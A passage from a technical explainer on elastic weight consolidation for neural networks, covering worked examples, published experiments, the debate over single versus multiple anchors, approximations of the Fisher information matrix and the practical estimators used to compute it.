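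The penalty's slope for parameter i is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,i). This is zero at the anchor, where training starts, so the first step with EWC is identical to one of ordinary fine-tuning. The slope grows in magnitude as the parameter moves away, and training settles where it cancels the slope of B's loss. If the slope of B's loss at that point is gᵢ, the parameter has moved by −gᵢ/(λFᵢ), so for a given gᵢ, doubling Fᵢ halves the movement.

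A very large λFᵢ can also make training unstable. With plain gradient descent, each step overshoots the anchor by more than the last if the learning rate times λFᵢ exceeds 2. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 400, this happens for any parameter with a Fisher value above 5.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two parameters, u and v, which are both zero after training on task A. The Fisher values are 10 for u and 0.1 for v, so the outputs on task A are a hundred times as sensitive to u. Suppose that the rise in A's loss is exactly the quadratic that EWC assumes, ½(10u² + 0.1v²). Task B's loss is half the squared distance to the point (1, 1):

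L_B = ½[(u − 1)² + (v − 1)²]

With λ = 1, setting the slopes of the EWC loss to zero gives (u − 1) + 10u = 0 and (v − 1) + 0.1v = 0, so u = 1/11 ≈ 0.091 and v = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. The sensitive parameter, u, moves 9% of the way to B's optimum, and the insensitive one, v, moves 91%. Task B's loss falls from 1 to 0.417, while task A's loss rises to only 0.083.

An L2 penalty moves both parameters equally. To reach the same loss of 0.417 on B, it has to let both of them move to 0.354, which costs 0.633 on task A, nearly eight times as much as with EWC. The table gives the same comparison for a weaker and a stronger EWC penalty, each time with L2 tuned to match EWC's loss on B:

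| EWC penalty strength λ | u and v with EWC | Loss on B | Loss on A with EWC | Loss on A with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1, 1 | 0 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.500, 0.990 | 0.125 | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.010, 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.013 | 0.235 |

Task A needs u near 0 and task B needs it near 1, so even with EWC, moving u to improve B makes A worse. The penalty here is A's true loss, so at λ = 1 EWC reaches the same solution as training on both tasks together. In the earlier example, where no L2 penalty reached the shared solution at u = 0, v = 2, EWC reaches it with any λ above zero, because v has a Fisher value of zero there and can make the whole change without penalty.

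Both examples flatter the method. The loss on A is a perfect parabola in each, and u and v don't interact.

### The 2017 experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on the scrambled digit tasks, training the network for 20 passes through each dataset before moving on to the next. Unlike plain gradient descent or an L2 penalty, EWC let the network learn task B well and keep its performance on task A.

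They also compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training and had been one of the better defences against forgetting until then. Earlier work with such standard methods had achieved reasonable results on at most two scrambles. For dropout, they tried 50 combinations of settings and stopped training on a new scramble when the error across all the scrambles so far began to rise, which requires held-back examples of the old tasks. Even so, dropout did not cope with longer sequences, whereas the error with EWC grew only modestly as they added tasks.

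*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* measured the overlap between the tasks' Fisher matrices to see whether the network used the same weights for different tasks. When two tasks differed only by a scrambled 8 by 8 pixel square in the middle of the picture, both depended on much the same weights in every layer. When the scramble covered a 26 by 26 square, nearly the whole picture, the early layers used largely separate weights for each task. The layers near the output still shared theirs, which makes sense because both tasks have the same ten possible answers.

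The Atari experiments were much more demanding. Each run used ten games, picked at random from 19 that a standard game-playing network, the DQN, could learn to play at human level when trained on each game separately. One network played the ten games in random order, returning to each several times. The penalty for a game took effect only after 20 million frames of play, and the researchers set λ to 400 after a search. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds for each set.

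With EWC the agents learned to play several games, whereas without it their total score stayed below 1 out of 10. They still did not match the total score of ten separate networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that errors in the Fisher estimate caused this shortfall, because adding noise to the weights suggested that the estimate treated some important parameters as unimportant.

These agents had other aids besides EWC. A separate model recognised which game was being played, each game had some parameters of its own, and recent play from each game went into a separate memory for replay. If the agents without EWC had these aids too, their scores show how little the aids achieved alone, but the result is still for EWC combined with them. Returning to earlier games also mattered, since the scores with and without EWC began to separate only once the agents returned to games that the penalty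 already protected. In a response to reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the developers of a rival method called UCL gave this as the reason EWC did less well in their own Atari tests, where each game came up only once.

### Three or more tasks

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third task, C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the parameters close to the values learned for both A and B, with a separate penalty for each. Each penalty is anchored at the parameter values reached at the end of training on its task.

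Huszár objected that Bayes' rule doesn't lead to this. After task B, the approximate posterior consists of B's loss plus the penalty for A. Training on B stopped at the minimum of that sum, θ_B, so the Laplace approximation should now be centred there. Its curvature at θ_B is the sum of the two tasks' curvatures. This gives a single penalty for use during training on C:

½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i) (θᵢ − θ_B,i)²

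The penalty has no separate anchor at θ_A because θ_B already reflects task A. Adding one would count task A's data twice, which would bias the network towards the tasks it learned earliest.

An example with one parameter shows the bias. Let A's loss be ½θ² and B's loss ½(θ − 1)², with λ = 1 throughout. Training on A ends at θ = 0, and training on B with the penalty for A ends at 0.5, which minimises the sum of their losses. Suppose task C's loss does not depend on θ, so only the penalty can move θ. Huszár's penalty leaves θ at 0.5. The two-anchor penalty is ½θ² + ½(θ − 0.5)², which is lowest at 0.25, so training on C moves θ halfway back to 0. A's loss falls from 0.125 to 0.031, but B's rises from 0.125 to 0.281.

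Moving the anchors of the separate penalties can make them agree with Bayes' rule. Huszár derives the correct positions, which in this example are 0 and 1, the minimum of each task's own loss. Keeping the penalties separate takes more storage, but someone who returns to an old dataset can then delete its penalty and compute a better one.

Huszár's argument about the derivation is sound, but it does not show how much the bias matters in practice. He concedes that larger values of λ for later tasks can offset the bias, and that it may never show up in experiments where λ is tuned automatically. His published letter, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), still called the method "remarkably effective". In *Reply to Huszár* (2018), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues defended their penalty as "empirically valid" and described its derivation as "inspired by"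 Bayesian reasoning, a weaker claim than that it follows from Bayes' rule. A NeurIPS reviewer cited the reply as a reason to consider the comparison "still in debate".

Both forms stayed in use. *Three types of incremental learning* compares methods using a version of EWC with a separate penalty and anchor for each earlier task, while *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* describes the single-anchor version as one of two popular approaches of its kind. The choice makes no difference when a customer fine-tunes a released model once, since there are only two tasks, but it matters if others then fine-tune the result.

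### Online EWC

The single-anchor version became known as online EWC through Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*. They worked mostly at DeepMind, and three of them had been on the original EWC team. Their version keeps one anchor, the parameter values after the latest task, and one running list of Fisher values. After task k, it updates the list as

F*_k = γ F*_(k−1) + F_k

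where F_k is the diagonal Fisher for the task just learned and γ is a number slightly below 1. The penalty for the next task uses γF*_k as its weights. Storage no longer grows with the number of tasks, and old tasks fade gradually. With γ = 0.95, the first task's Fisher values count for only 8% of their original weight by the time the network trains on its fiftieth task. Schwarz and colleagues regard this fading as useful, because a network of fixed size eventually has to give up something old to learn anything new.

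The running sum is a further approximation, because online EWC keeps using task A's Fisher values after the anchor has moved from the point where they were computed. Recomputing them at each new anchor would be more accurate, but would require the old data and a lot of computation.

Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher to a standard size before adding it, so that every task gets equal protection. They argue that without rescaling, a policy that nearly always picks the same action would get a larger Fisher and therefore more protection. In the logistic unit, however, a more confident output has a smaller Fisher value, so the direction of the effect must depend on the network. Rescaling removes the difference in either case, but it departs from the Bayesian derivation, in which a task should count for more if its data constrain the parameters more.

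They compared the versions on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, by training one small network on 50 alphabets in turn. The table gives the average test score over all the alphabets, in per cent, after one pass through the sequence and after five:

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.2 | 60.7 | 0.2 million |
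| EWC, one anchor per task | 67.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0 | 79.2 | 0.4 million |
| A separate network for each alphabet | 88.3 | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC did slightly better than the original with about a twenty-fifth of the storage. The gap of about three points is no larger than the variation between different orders of the alphabets, so it does little to settle the dispute about anchors. Still, the extra anchors brought no benefit in this experiment.

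The original EWC, which keeps separate anchors, did better than online EWC in a different setting. Schwarz and colleagues trained a tiny network on five scrambled digit tasks, without tuning any hyperparameters. The original scored higher on all five after 500 or 1,000 training steps per task. After 10,000 steps, its pull towards the earliest parameters made it harder to retain the most recent tasks, the bias Huszár had predicted.

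By this derivation, Huszár's single anchor is correct only if training on B has reached the minimum of B's loss plus the penalty for A, so short training favours separate anchors. If training stops early, θ_B does not yet balance the two tasks properly, and centring the whole penalty there discards the information about A in the old anchor.

Either version can slow new learning. In a sequence of six Atari games, Schwarz and colleagues found that a network trained with EWC or online EWC scored only about half as much on a new game as a dedicated network trained on that game alone. Ordinary fine-tuning after one earlier game beat the dedicated network by 17%. They attribute the shortfall to the build-up of Fisher penalties over many tasks, but their figures fit this poorly, because most of the shortfall was already present after one earlier game. With EWC, the score on the new game was 55%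 of the dedicated network's after one earlier game and 54% after five. With online EWC, it was 53% and 57%.

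## What the diagonal approximation leaves out

The full Fisher has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it would be enough, but that is still two million terabytes. The diagonal has a billion entries and fits into 4 gigabytes. It is also quick to compute, because EWC's running time is linear in the number of parameters and training examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues contrast this with ELLA, an earlier method that has to invert a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. Researchers had therefore used ELLA mainly for linear and logistic regression.

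An off-diagonal entry is the average product of two parameters' slopes. It is positive if raising either parameter tends to shift the output probabilities in the same way, and negative if the two shifts tend to be opposite. Without these entries, the EWC penalty doesn't reflect whether changes to different parameters reinforce or cancel each other.

### Correlated parameters

Suppose that a network has two parameters and that its Fisher after task A is

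F = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]]

The KL divergence for a small move is then ½(δ₁² + δ₂² + 1.98 δ₁δ₂). The diagonal approximation keeps the two squares and drops the product. For any move of length 1 the squares add up to 1, so the approximation gives a divergence of 0.5 in every direction. The true divergence is 0.995, about twice that estimate, if both parameters rise equally, and 0.005, a hundredth of it, if one rises while the other falls by the same amount.

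The table shows how this affects training when A's loss rises by exactly the true cost, B's loss is half the squared distance to B's optimum, and λ is 1.

| B's optimum | Penalty | Parameters after training | Loss on B | Rise in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Diagonal | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.498 |
| (1, 1) | Full Fisher | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.443 | 0.223 |
| (1, −1) | Diagonal | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.250 | 0.003 |
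| (1, −1) | Full Fisher | 0.99, −0.99 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

When B requires both parameters to rise, the diagonal penalty lets them move too far, and A's loss rises more than twice as much as with the full matrix. When B requires them to move apart, the diagonal penalty stops them halfway, although going the rest of the way would barely have raised A's loss. Changing λ can't fix both problems, because raising it worsens the second and lowering it worsens the first.

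The underestimate grows with the number of correlated parameters. If every entry of an n by n Fisher matrix is 1, the full penalty for a move is half the square of the sum of the parameter changes. A move of length 1 spread equally over the parameters increases each by 1/√n, so the changes add up to √n and the full penalty is n/2. The diagonal approximation gives ½, which is too low by a factor of n. This is the largest error possible for any Fisher matrix of that size.

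For example, if a million such parameters each rise by one millionth, the changes add up to 1 and the true penalty is 0.5, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.0000005. Many small, coordinated changes can therefore go almost unpenalised, even when together they change the model's outputs a great deal. Raising λ a millionfold would give this move the right penalty, but it would also apply the same penalty to moves of equal size in the 999,999 directions perpendicular to it, where the true penalty is zero.

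If the parameter changes were random and independent, the products δᵢδⱼ would be positive as often as negative, so the off-diagonal terms would cancel on average and the diagonal would give the right expected penalty. But gradient descent moves each parameter in whichever direction improves the outputs on task B, so parameters that influence the outputs in the same way tend to move together.

Ordinary networks also produce positive correlations. The slope for a weight is its input activation times the slope for the unit it feeds. For two weights into the same unit, the Fisher entry is therefore the average of the product of the two activations and the square of the unit's slope. ReLU activations are never negative, so when the inputs come from a ReLU layer, this entry can't be negative either. The full Fisher penalty for raising all the weights into such a unit by the same amount is therefore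 at least as large as the diagonal penalty, and larger whenever two of the unit's inputs are active together.

### The noise test on Breakout

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher estimate by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single Atari game, Breakout in the published example. They used three shapes of noise and varied its size. For each setting, they averaged the score over ten full games, drawing fresh noise at every time step.

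One kind of noise was equally strong for all weights. A second varied with the inverse of the diagonal Fisher, so weights with low Fisher values received more noise, much as EWC lets them move further. The third affected only the null space of the Fisher, which for a diagonal matrix means the weights whose Fisher value is zero. According to the estimate, changing these weights does not affect the network's output.

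Inverse-Fisher noise lowered the agent's score less than uniform noise did, whichever game it had learned, so the diagonal carries information about which weights matter. But noise in the null space, which should have been harmless, lowered the score just as much as inverse-Fisher noise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method overstates the certainty that some parameters are unimportant, and they considered this probably its chief limitation.

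The missing off-diagonal entries can't explain the null-space result. A parameter's exact Fisher value is an average of squared slopes, so it is zero only if the parameter's slope is zero for every input and every possible output. Its off-diagonal entries, which are averages of that slope multiplied by other parameters' slopes, are then zero too. Either the estimated values were wrongly zero, for instance because they came from too few frames of play, or the noise was too large for a measure that describes only small changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues blame the reliance on curvature at a single point, and suggest Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight, as a possible improvement.

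The encouraging results with uniform and inverse-Fisher noise don't show whether correlations between weights matter, because the noise changed each weight independently. For small independent changes, the effects of the off-diagonal entries cancel out on average. A test of those effects would have to change many weights in a correlated way, as training does.

### How much of the matrix is off the diagonal

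Researchers can compute the full Fisher for very small networks and compare it with its diagonal. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) makes this comparison for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters. The network learned two groups of MNIST digits in sequence and had to classify each digit without knowing which group it came from.

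The overlap between the full Fisher and an approximation is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is 1 when the two matrices differ only by a positive constant factor and 0 when those products sum to zero. The overlap was about 0.09 for the diagonal and about 0.01 for the identity matrix, which corresponds to an L2 penalty. The square of the diagonal's overlap is the diagonal's share of the sum of all squared entries in the full Fisher, here about 0.8%.

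Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, found that the diagonal held a much larger share, 40.8% of what they call the matrix's energy, in one layer of 100 weights, also trained on MNIST. The matrix's smaller size alone may explain much of the difference. With n fully correlated parameters of equal sensitivity, the diagonal's share of the squared entries is 1/n, so it shrinks as the matrix grows even if the correlations stay equally strong. Nobody can make this comparison for a whole language model, but there is no reason to expect the diagonal's share to be larger there.

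The diagonal can still be useful when the overlap is low. De Haan and colleagues trained the network on the second group of digits with several methods, all adjusted to reach 90% accuracy on it after the same number of steps. The network forgot less of the first group with EWC than with ordinary training. They also derived an upper bound on forgetting with EWC that grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because the diagonal omits interactions. Forgetting can grow that fast, as in the case of n fully correlated parameters, but the bound doesn't imply that it will in a typical network.

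### Other ways to score single parameters

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced Synaptic Intelligence (SI), a well-known alternative to EWC that replaces the Fisher value with a different measure of importance. SI calculates this measure during training on the old task. At each step, it multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter by the change in that parameter and reverses the sign, which estimates how much the change reduced the loss. It sums these estimates over training and divides the total by the square of the distance between the parameter's starting and final values. For a one-parameter loss shaped like a parabola, this ratio is half the curvature if training ends at the minimum.

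Synaptic intelligence (SI) needs no extra pass through the data after training. After learning six image-classification tasks in sequence, networks trained with SI had similar accuracy on all six, while networks trained without it did worse on the older tasks.

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS, 2018) measures sensitivity after training. For each parameter, it computes the derivative of the sum of the squared output probabilities and averages the absolute value over the inputs. Like the Fisher, this requires no labels.

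Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that the two methods both approximate the square root of the diagonal Fisher, although they appear to have little in common with each other or with EWC. When the network is confident, the most probable class dominates the MAS measure, which is then close to an average absolute slope. The Fisher value is an average squared slope, and for many distributions its square root is proportional to the average absolute slope. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9 on scrambled digits and nearly 1 on photographs.

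SI's link to the Fisher information is an unintended result of how people compute it. Each training step uses the gradient on a small batch, which is the true gradient plus noise. SI uses the same batch to estimate the slope and to make the step, so the noise is multiplied by itself and adds a positive bias. Benzing found this bias to be five to six times as large as the quantity SI is meant to measure. Both he and the inventors of SI used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Dividing a squared gradient by that square root gives about the square root itself. Because the running average is a rough estimate of the diagonal Fisher, SI roughly measures the square root of the diagonal Fisher.

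He then tested the two parts separately. SI without the bias scored 96.3% on the scrambled digits and 72.5% on the photographs, compared with 97.2% and 74.4% for ordinary SI. A version that used only the bias scored 97.2% and 75.1%. The bias, which comes from noise, therefore performed at least as well alone as ordinary SI did, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation of why SI succeeds. As his argument predicts, SI got worse with large batches, which contain less noise. Its score on the photographs fell to 70.0%, while a measure taken directly from Adam's running average stayed at 74.4%.

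Taking the square root reduces the contrast between parameters. If one Fisher value is a hundred times another, the square-root penalty for an equal change is only ten times as large. Benzing knows of no theoretical justification for the root in this setting, and it made little difference in his tests, where penalties based on the Fisher and on its square root scored 73.1% and 73.5% on the photographs. Neither penalty accounts for correlations between parameters. In the two-parameter example above, both diagonal entries are 1, so taking the root doesn't change the penalty.

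### Kronecker-factored blocks

A better approximation has to keep some off-diagonal entries without storing each one. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the interactions between weights in the same layer and drop those between layers, so the Fisher consists of one block per layer. They compress each block with K-FAC, which uses the fact that a weight's slope is its incoming activation times the slope for the receiving unit.

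On a single example, every entry in the block is a product of two activations and two unit slopes. The products of activations form one small matrix, and the products of unit slopes form another. The whole block is the Kronecker product of these two matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For a full dataset, K-FAC averages the two small matrices separately and takes the Kronecker product of the averages. This is exact only if the activations and the slopes vary independently.

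If A is the averaged matrix for the activations, G the one for the unit slopes, and Δ the change in the layer's weight matrix, the penalty for the layer is

(λ/2) Σ_ab Δ_ab (G Δ A)_ab

A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its full Fisher block would have 280 trillion entries. The Kronecker factors A and G together have 33.6 million, only twice as many as the diagonal. The saving is smaller for LoRA. At rank 16, one of the two thin matrices trained for such a layer has 65,536 weights, but its A still has 16.8 million entries, 256 times as many as the diagonal. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) nevertheless applies Laplace approximations to methods like LoRA, and describes the Kronecker version as more accurate than the diagonal one.

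Ritter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 scrambled digit tasks in turn. With the Kronecker-factored Fisher and a single anchor, the network averaged over 90% accuracy across all 50 tasks after the last one, almost as good as a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal versions did clearly worse. The choice of matrix mattered more than whether the method used one anchor or one per task.

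Ritter and colleagues also varied λ. With λ = 1, the network gradually forgot the first task under either approximation, though more slowly with the Kronecker version. With λ = 3, the Kronecker version did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. They found no λ that gave this balance with the diagonal version, as one would expect from the two-parameter example. With λ = 100, the network remembered the first task but learned new ones poorly under both approximations.

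In another experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on five image datasets, each with ten classes and its own output layer. The table lists the datasets in training order and gives the test accuracy on each, in per cent, after training on all five. Both Fisher penalties use a single anchor.

| Dataset | SI | Diagonal Fisher | Kronecker-factored Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 87.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 |
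| notMNIST (letters) | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.6 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 77.4 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.6 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Average | 77.2 | 82.7 | 85.4 |

The Kronecker version gained most on the last two datasets. The diagonal penalty had protected the early tasks fairly well but limited later learning, as in the example where it stopped the parameters halfway. With SI, the network learned the photographs well but forgot more of the early tasks. SI may approximate the square root of the Fisher in Benzing's experiments, but it evidently doesn't behave like the diagonal penalty everywhere.

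But when the same researchers split MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, the Kronecker version did only slightly better than the diagonal one, although it needed a weaker penalty.

### Rotating the parameters first

Correlations between parameters depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-parameter example, we can replace u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The Fisher matrix for these new parameters has 1.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so an EWC penalty on them equals the penalty that uses the full matrix.

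Liu and colleagues apply this idea to whole networks. Finding the right rotation for all the parameters together would require the full Fisher, so they rotate each layer separately. They insert a fixed matrix before each layer and another after it, then adjust the layer's weights so that the network still computes the same function. The two matrices come from the averages that K-FAC uses, one over the incoming activations and one over the slopes for the layer's outputs. Training on the new task then changes only the rotated weights, under an ordinary diagonal penalty. In the layer of 100 weights, the rotation raised the share of energy on the diagonal from 40.8% to 74.4%.

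They split each of four image datasets into two tasks and tested the network without indicating which task a picture belonged to. Average accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.1% on MNIST, from 37.5% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100, from 45.3% to 48.4% on photographs of birds, and from 50.4% to 52.5% on photographs of human actions. Accuracy on the old task improved in all four cases. On the birds and the actions, however, accuracy on the new task was 3.4 and 5.8 percentage points lower than with plain EWC, so part of the improvement on the old task there may only reflect a stronger penalty.

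Rotation helped more clearly when the actions were split into a longer sequence of four tasks. It raised the final average accuracy from 23.0% to 37.2% and improved accuracy on every task, including the newest. Accuracy on the first task still fell from 81.5% to 12.0%, though with plain EWC it fell to zero.

### Keeping a single direction

If nearly all the sensitivity lies along one direction, it may be enough to store that direction. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, make this case for diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. When an image is almost pure noise, the best estimate of the noise is little more than a rescaled copy of the input. They argue that the gradients for different images then all point along nearly the same line as their average, μ. The penalty becomes

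(λ/2) c (μᵀδ)²

where c is a number that sets the scale. This takes about as much storage as the diagonal, because μ has one entry per parameter.

They checked this on an MNIST diffusion model small enough that they could compute the full empirical Fisher matrix, using training-loss gradients from 1,024 samples at each noise level. The largest eigenvalue was typically ten to a hundred times the second largest. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as the error from replacing the whole matrix with zeros. De Haan's overlap of 0.09 corresponds to a relative error of 0.996, so the two measurements agree closely even though the networks are very different.

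The better approximation did not reduce forgetting by itself. Wang and colleagues trained larger diffusion models on new classes of images in stages, and measured forgetting as the rise in FID, a standard distance between generated and real pictures, from the end of each stage to the end of training. Lower values are better:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
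| Diagonal penalty | 51.1 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 penalty | 58.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
| Replay | 2.3 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 5.2 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

With replay, the new model also learns to match the old model's outputs on images that the old model generated. Without replay, the model forgot slightly more with the rank-1 penalty than with the diagonal one on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that the solutions for successive tasks may lie too far apart for any such penalty to connect them, and that replay brings them closer. Another possible reason is that the rank-1 penalty resists movement only along μ, leaving every other direction free, including directions that become sensitive once the parameters have moved.

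When combined with replay, the rank-1 penalty was the best method on every dataset, while the diagonal penalty did worse than replay alone on three of the four. These results are averages over only three runs, and the ImageNet figures vary considerably between runs. The experiments also used a fixed penalty strength, λ, of 15,000. The two penalties differ in size for the same parameter change, so tuning λ separately for each might have changed the gap.

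### What the full Fisher cannot fix

De Haan and colleagues also trained their small network with a penalty based on the full Fisher, which avoids the diagonal approximation. The network still could not tell the two groups of digits apart. The loss over all the digits fell at first, then rose as training on the second group continued. Each example from the second group trains the network to give lower probabilities to the digits in the first, and the size and direction of this effect vary by example. A penalty on the parameters adds the same correction whatever the example is, so it can offset the effect only on average.

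De Haan and colleagues suspect that a stored Fisher also goes out of date as the parameters move. On Ritter and colleagues' 50 scrambled digit tasks, however, recomputing the curvature of all the old tasks at each new anchor made no significant difference. De Haan and colleagues' method, Equilibrium Fisher Control, stores only the diagonal but lets the network's activity settle under competing signals from the old and new tasks before each update. It raised the loss on the old digits about as much as the full Fisher did, but lost less accuracy on them. Settling takes many passes through the network for every training step, and they concede that the method does not scale well to larger networks.

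## Computing the diagonal, and why confident models score near zero

Researchers who use only the diagonal compute it in ways that give very different numbers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe their computation in detail and released no official code. Van de Ven found several versions online, and notes that researchers who use EWC rarely explain in their papers which one they used.

### Five estimators

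Let gᵢ(x, y) be the slope of log p(y | x, θ) for parameter i, computed at the anchor. The exact estimator applies the definition of the Fisher to the old task's N training inputs:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_y p(y | x) gᵢ(x, y)²

Computing the diagonal exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible output for each input. An image classifier with two classes needs two gradients per picture. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 gradients for each token of text, which is impractical.

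A cheaper version keeps the sum over outputs but uses only a random sample S of n inputs:

Fᵢ = (1/n) Σ_(x in S) Σ_y p(y | x) gᵢ(x, y)²

Another way to save time is to keep all the inputs but draw one output ŷ from the model for each:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σ_x gᵢ(x, ŷ)²

Sampling an output from the model gives a noisier estimate than the exact value, but the estimate is unbiased because an output with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30% of the time. For a language model, this means sampling a response to each prompt from the model itself and computing the gradient for that response.

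The empirical Fisher uses the label y from the training data instead:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σ_(x,y) gᵢ(x, y)²

The last estimator probably owes its existence to a feature of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks. PyTorch normally returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples, so getting a separate gradient for each example means processing them one at a time. Many programs skip this and square the batch gradient. With N/b batches B of b examples each, they compute

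Fᵢ = (b/N) Σ_B [ (1/b) Σ_((x,y) in B) gᵢ(x, y) ]²

Van de Ven's printed formula has a sum inside the brackets, but his results fit an average better. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square batch gradients, so he thinks this is probably the most common version in published work.

### Squaring before or after averaging

If a batch has two examples and a parameter has a slope of +3 on one and −3 on the other, the average of the squared slopes is 9, but the square of the average slope is 0 because the slopes cancel. The batched estimator therefore gives the parameter no protection, even though it strongly affects the probabilities of both answers.

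At a minimum of the loss, each parameter's slopes average to zero over the training data, so squaring the average over a single batch containing all the data would give every parameter a value of zero. In smaller random batches, the slopes cancel less completely. If a parameter's slopes have mean m and variance s², the average of their squares is m² + s², while the square of their average over a batch of b examples is typically about m² + s²/b. At the minimum m is zero, so the batched value is too small by a factor of b. If training stopped short of the minimum, the factor differs between parameters, so batching also distorts how much protection they get relative to each other.

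Drawing the labels from the model solves this problem. For every input, the slope averages to zero over the model's own outputs, so products of slopes from different examples also average to zero, even away from a minimum. Squaring the batch's average slope and multiplying by the batch size b therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the exact diagonal. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) credit this result to earlier work by Lin and colleagues. The estimate takes only one gradient computation per batch, but it is noisier because each batch contributes one square instead of b.

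### How much the choice matters

Van de Ven compared the five estimators on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He split each dataset into five tasks of two classes and gave the network a separate output layer for each task. For MNIST he used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, and for CIFAR-10 a reduced ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. He repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds and tried a wide range of λ for each estimator. The table gives the final network's average accuracy (%) over all five tasks at the best λ, and the total training time.

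| Estimator | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Seconds, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched, b = 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On the digits, all five did about equally well. On the photographs, the exact Fisher beat the batched version by 1.5 percentage points. Van de Ven considers this a real difference, but each of the two averages has a standard error of about 0.65. If the runs were independent, the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Using EWC with any of the estimators gains about 14 points over not using it. The exact computation on 500 inputs was as fast as the batched one and scored at least as well on the photographs, so Van de Ven recommends using fewer inputs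 rather than a cruder formula.

The estimators differed much more in which values of λ worked. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, as expected if its values are about 128 times too small. Someone who copies λ from a paper that used the exact Fisher into a program that squares batch gradients may therefore train with almost no penalty. Van de Ven advises against copying λ unless the two implementations match in every detail.

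### Recycling Adam's running average

Li and colleagues tested whether Adam's running average of squared batch gradients, which training produces anyway, can replace a separately computed Fisher. The average differs from the exact diagonal in three ways: Adam squares the gradient after averaging it over the batch, it uses the labels in the data, and it includes gradients from earlier parameter values. With the usual decay rate, gradients from about the last thousand steps dominate the average.

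They used it in EWC on three sequences of image tasks, again with a separate output layer or a known task at test time, and compared it with the empirical Fisher. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Tasks | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average, rescaled | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 95.93 |
| Scrambled MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

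Li and colleagues describe the recycled average as slightly better than the Fisher in EWC, but in these figures it is slightly worse on all three. It does save time, since computing the Fisher after each of the first nine CIFAR-100 tasks took 1,246 seconds in total, while loading and rescaling Adam's average took less than one second.

Li and colleagues got the best results by multiplying the recycled average by the number of examples used for the ordinary Fisher, a rule they found by experiment and cannot justify theoretically. Without this rescaling, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was 61.53%, no better than with no penalty. The recycled average also did badly in a harder version of the scrambled digits, in which the network had to work out which scramble a picture came from. It scored 29.6%, compared with 48.3% for the empirical Fisher and 46.7% without a penalty.

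Downloaded models rarely include the optimiser's running averages. Even when they do, the averages come from the data the developer used in the last stage of training, so users can't target a particular ability by choosing the inputs.
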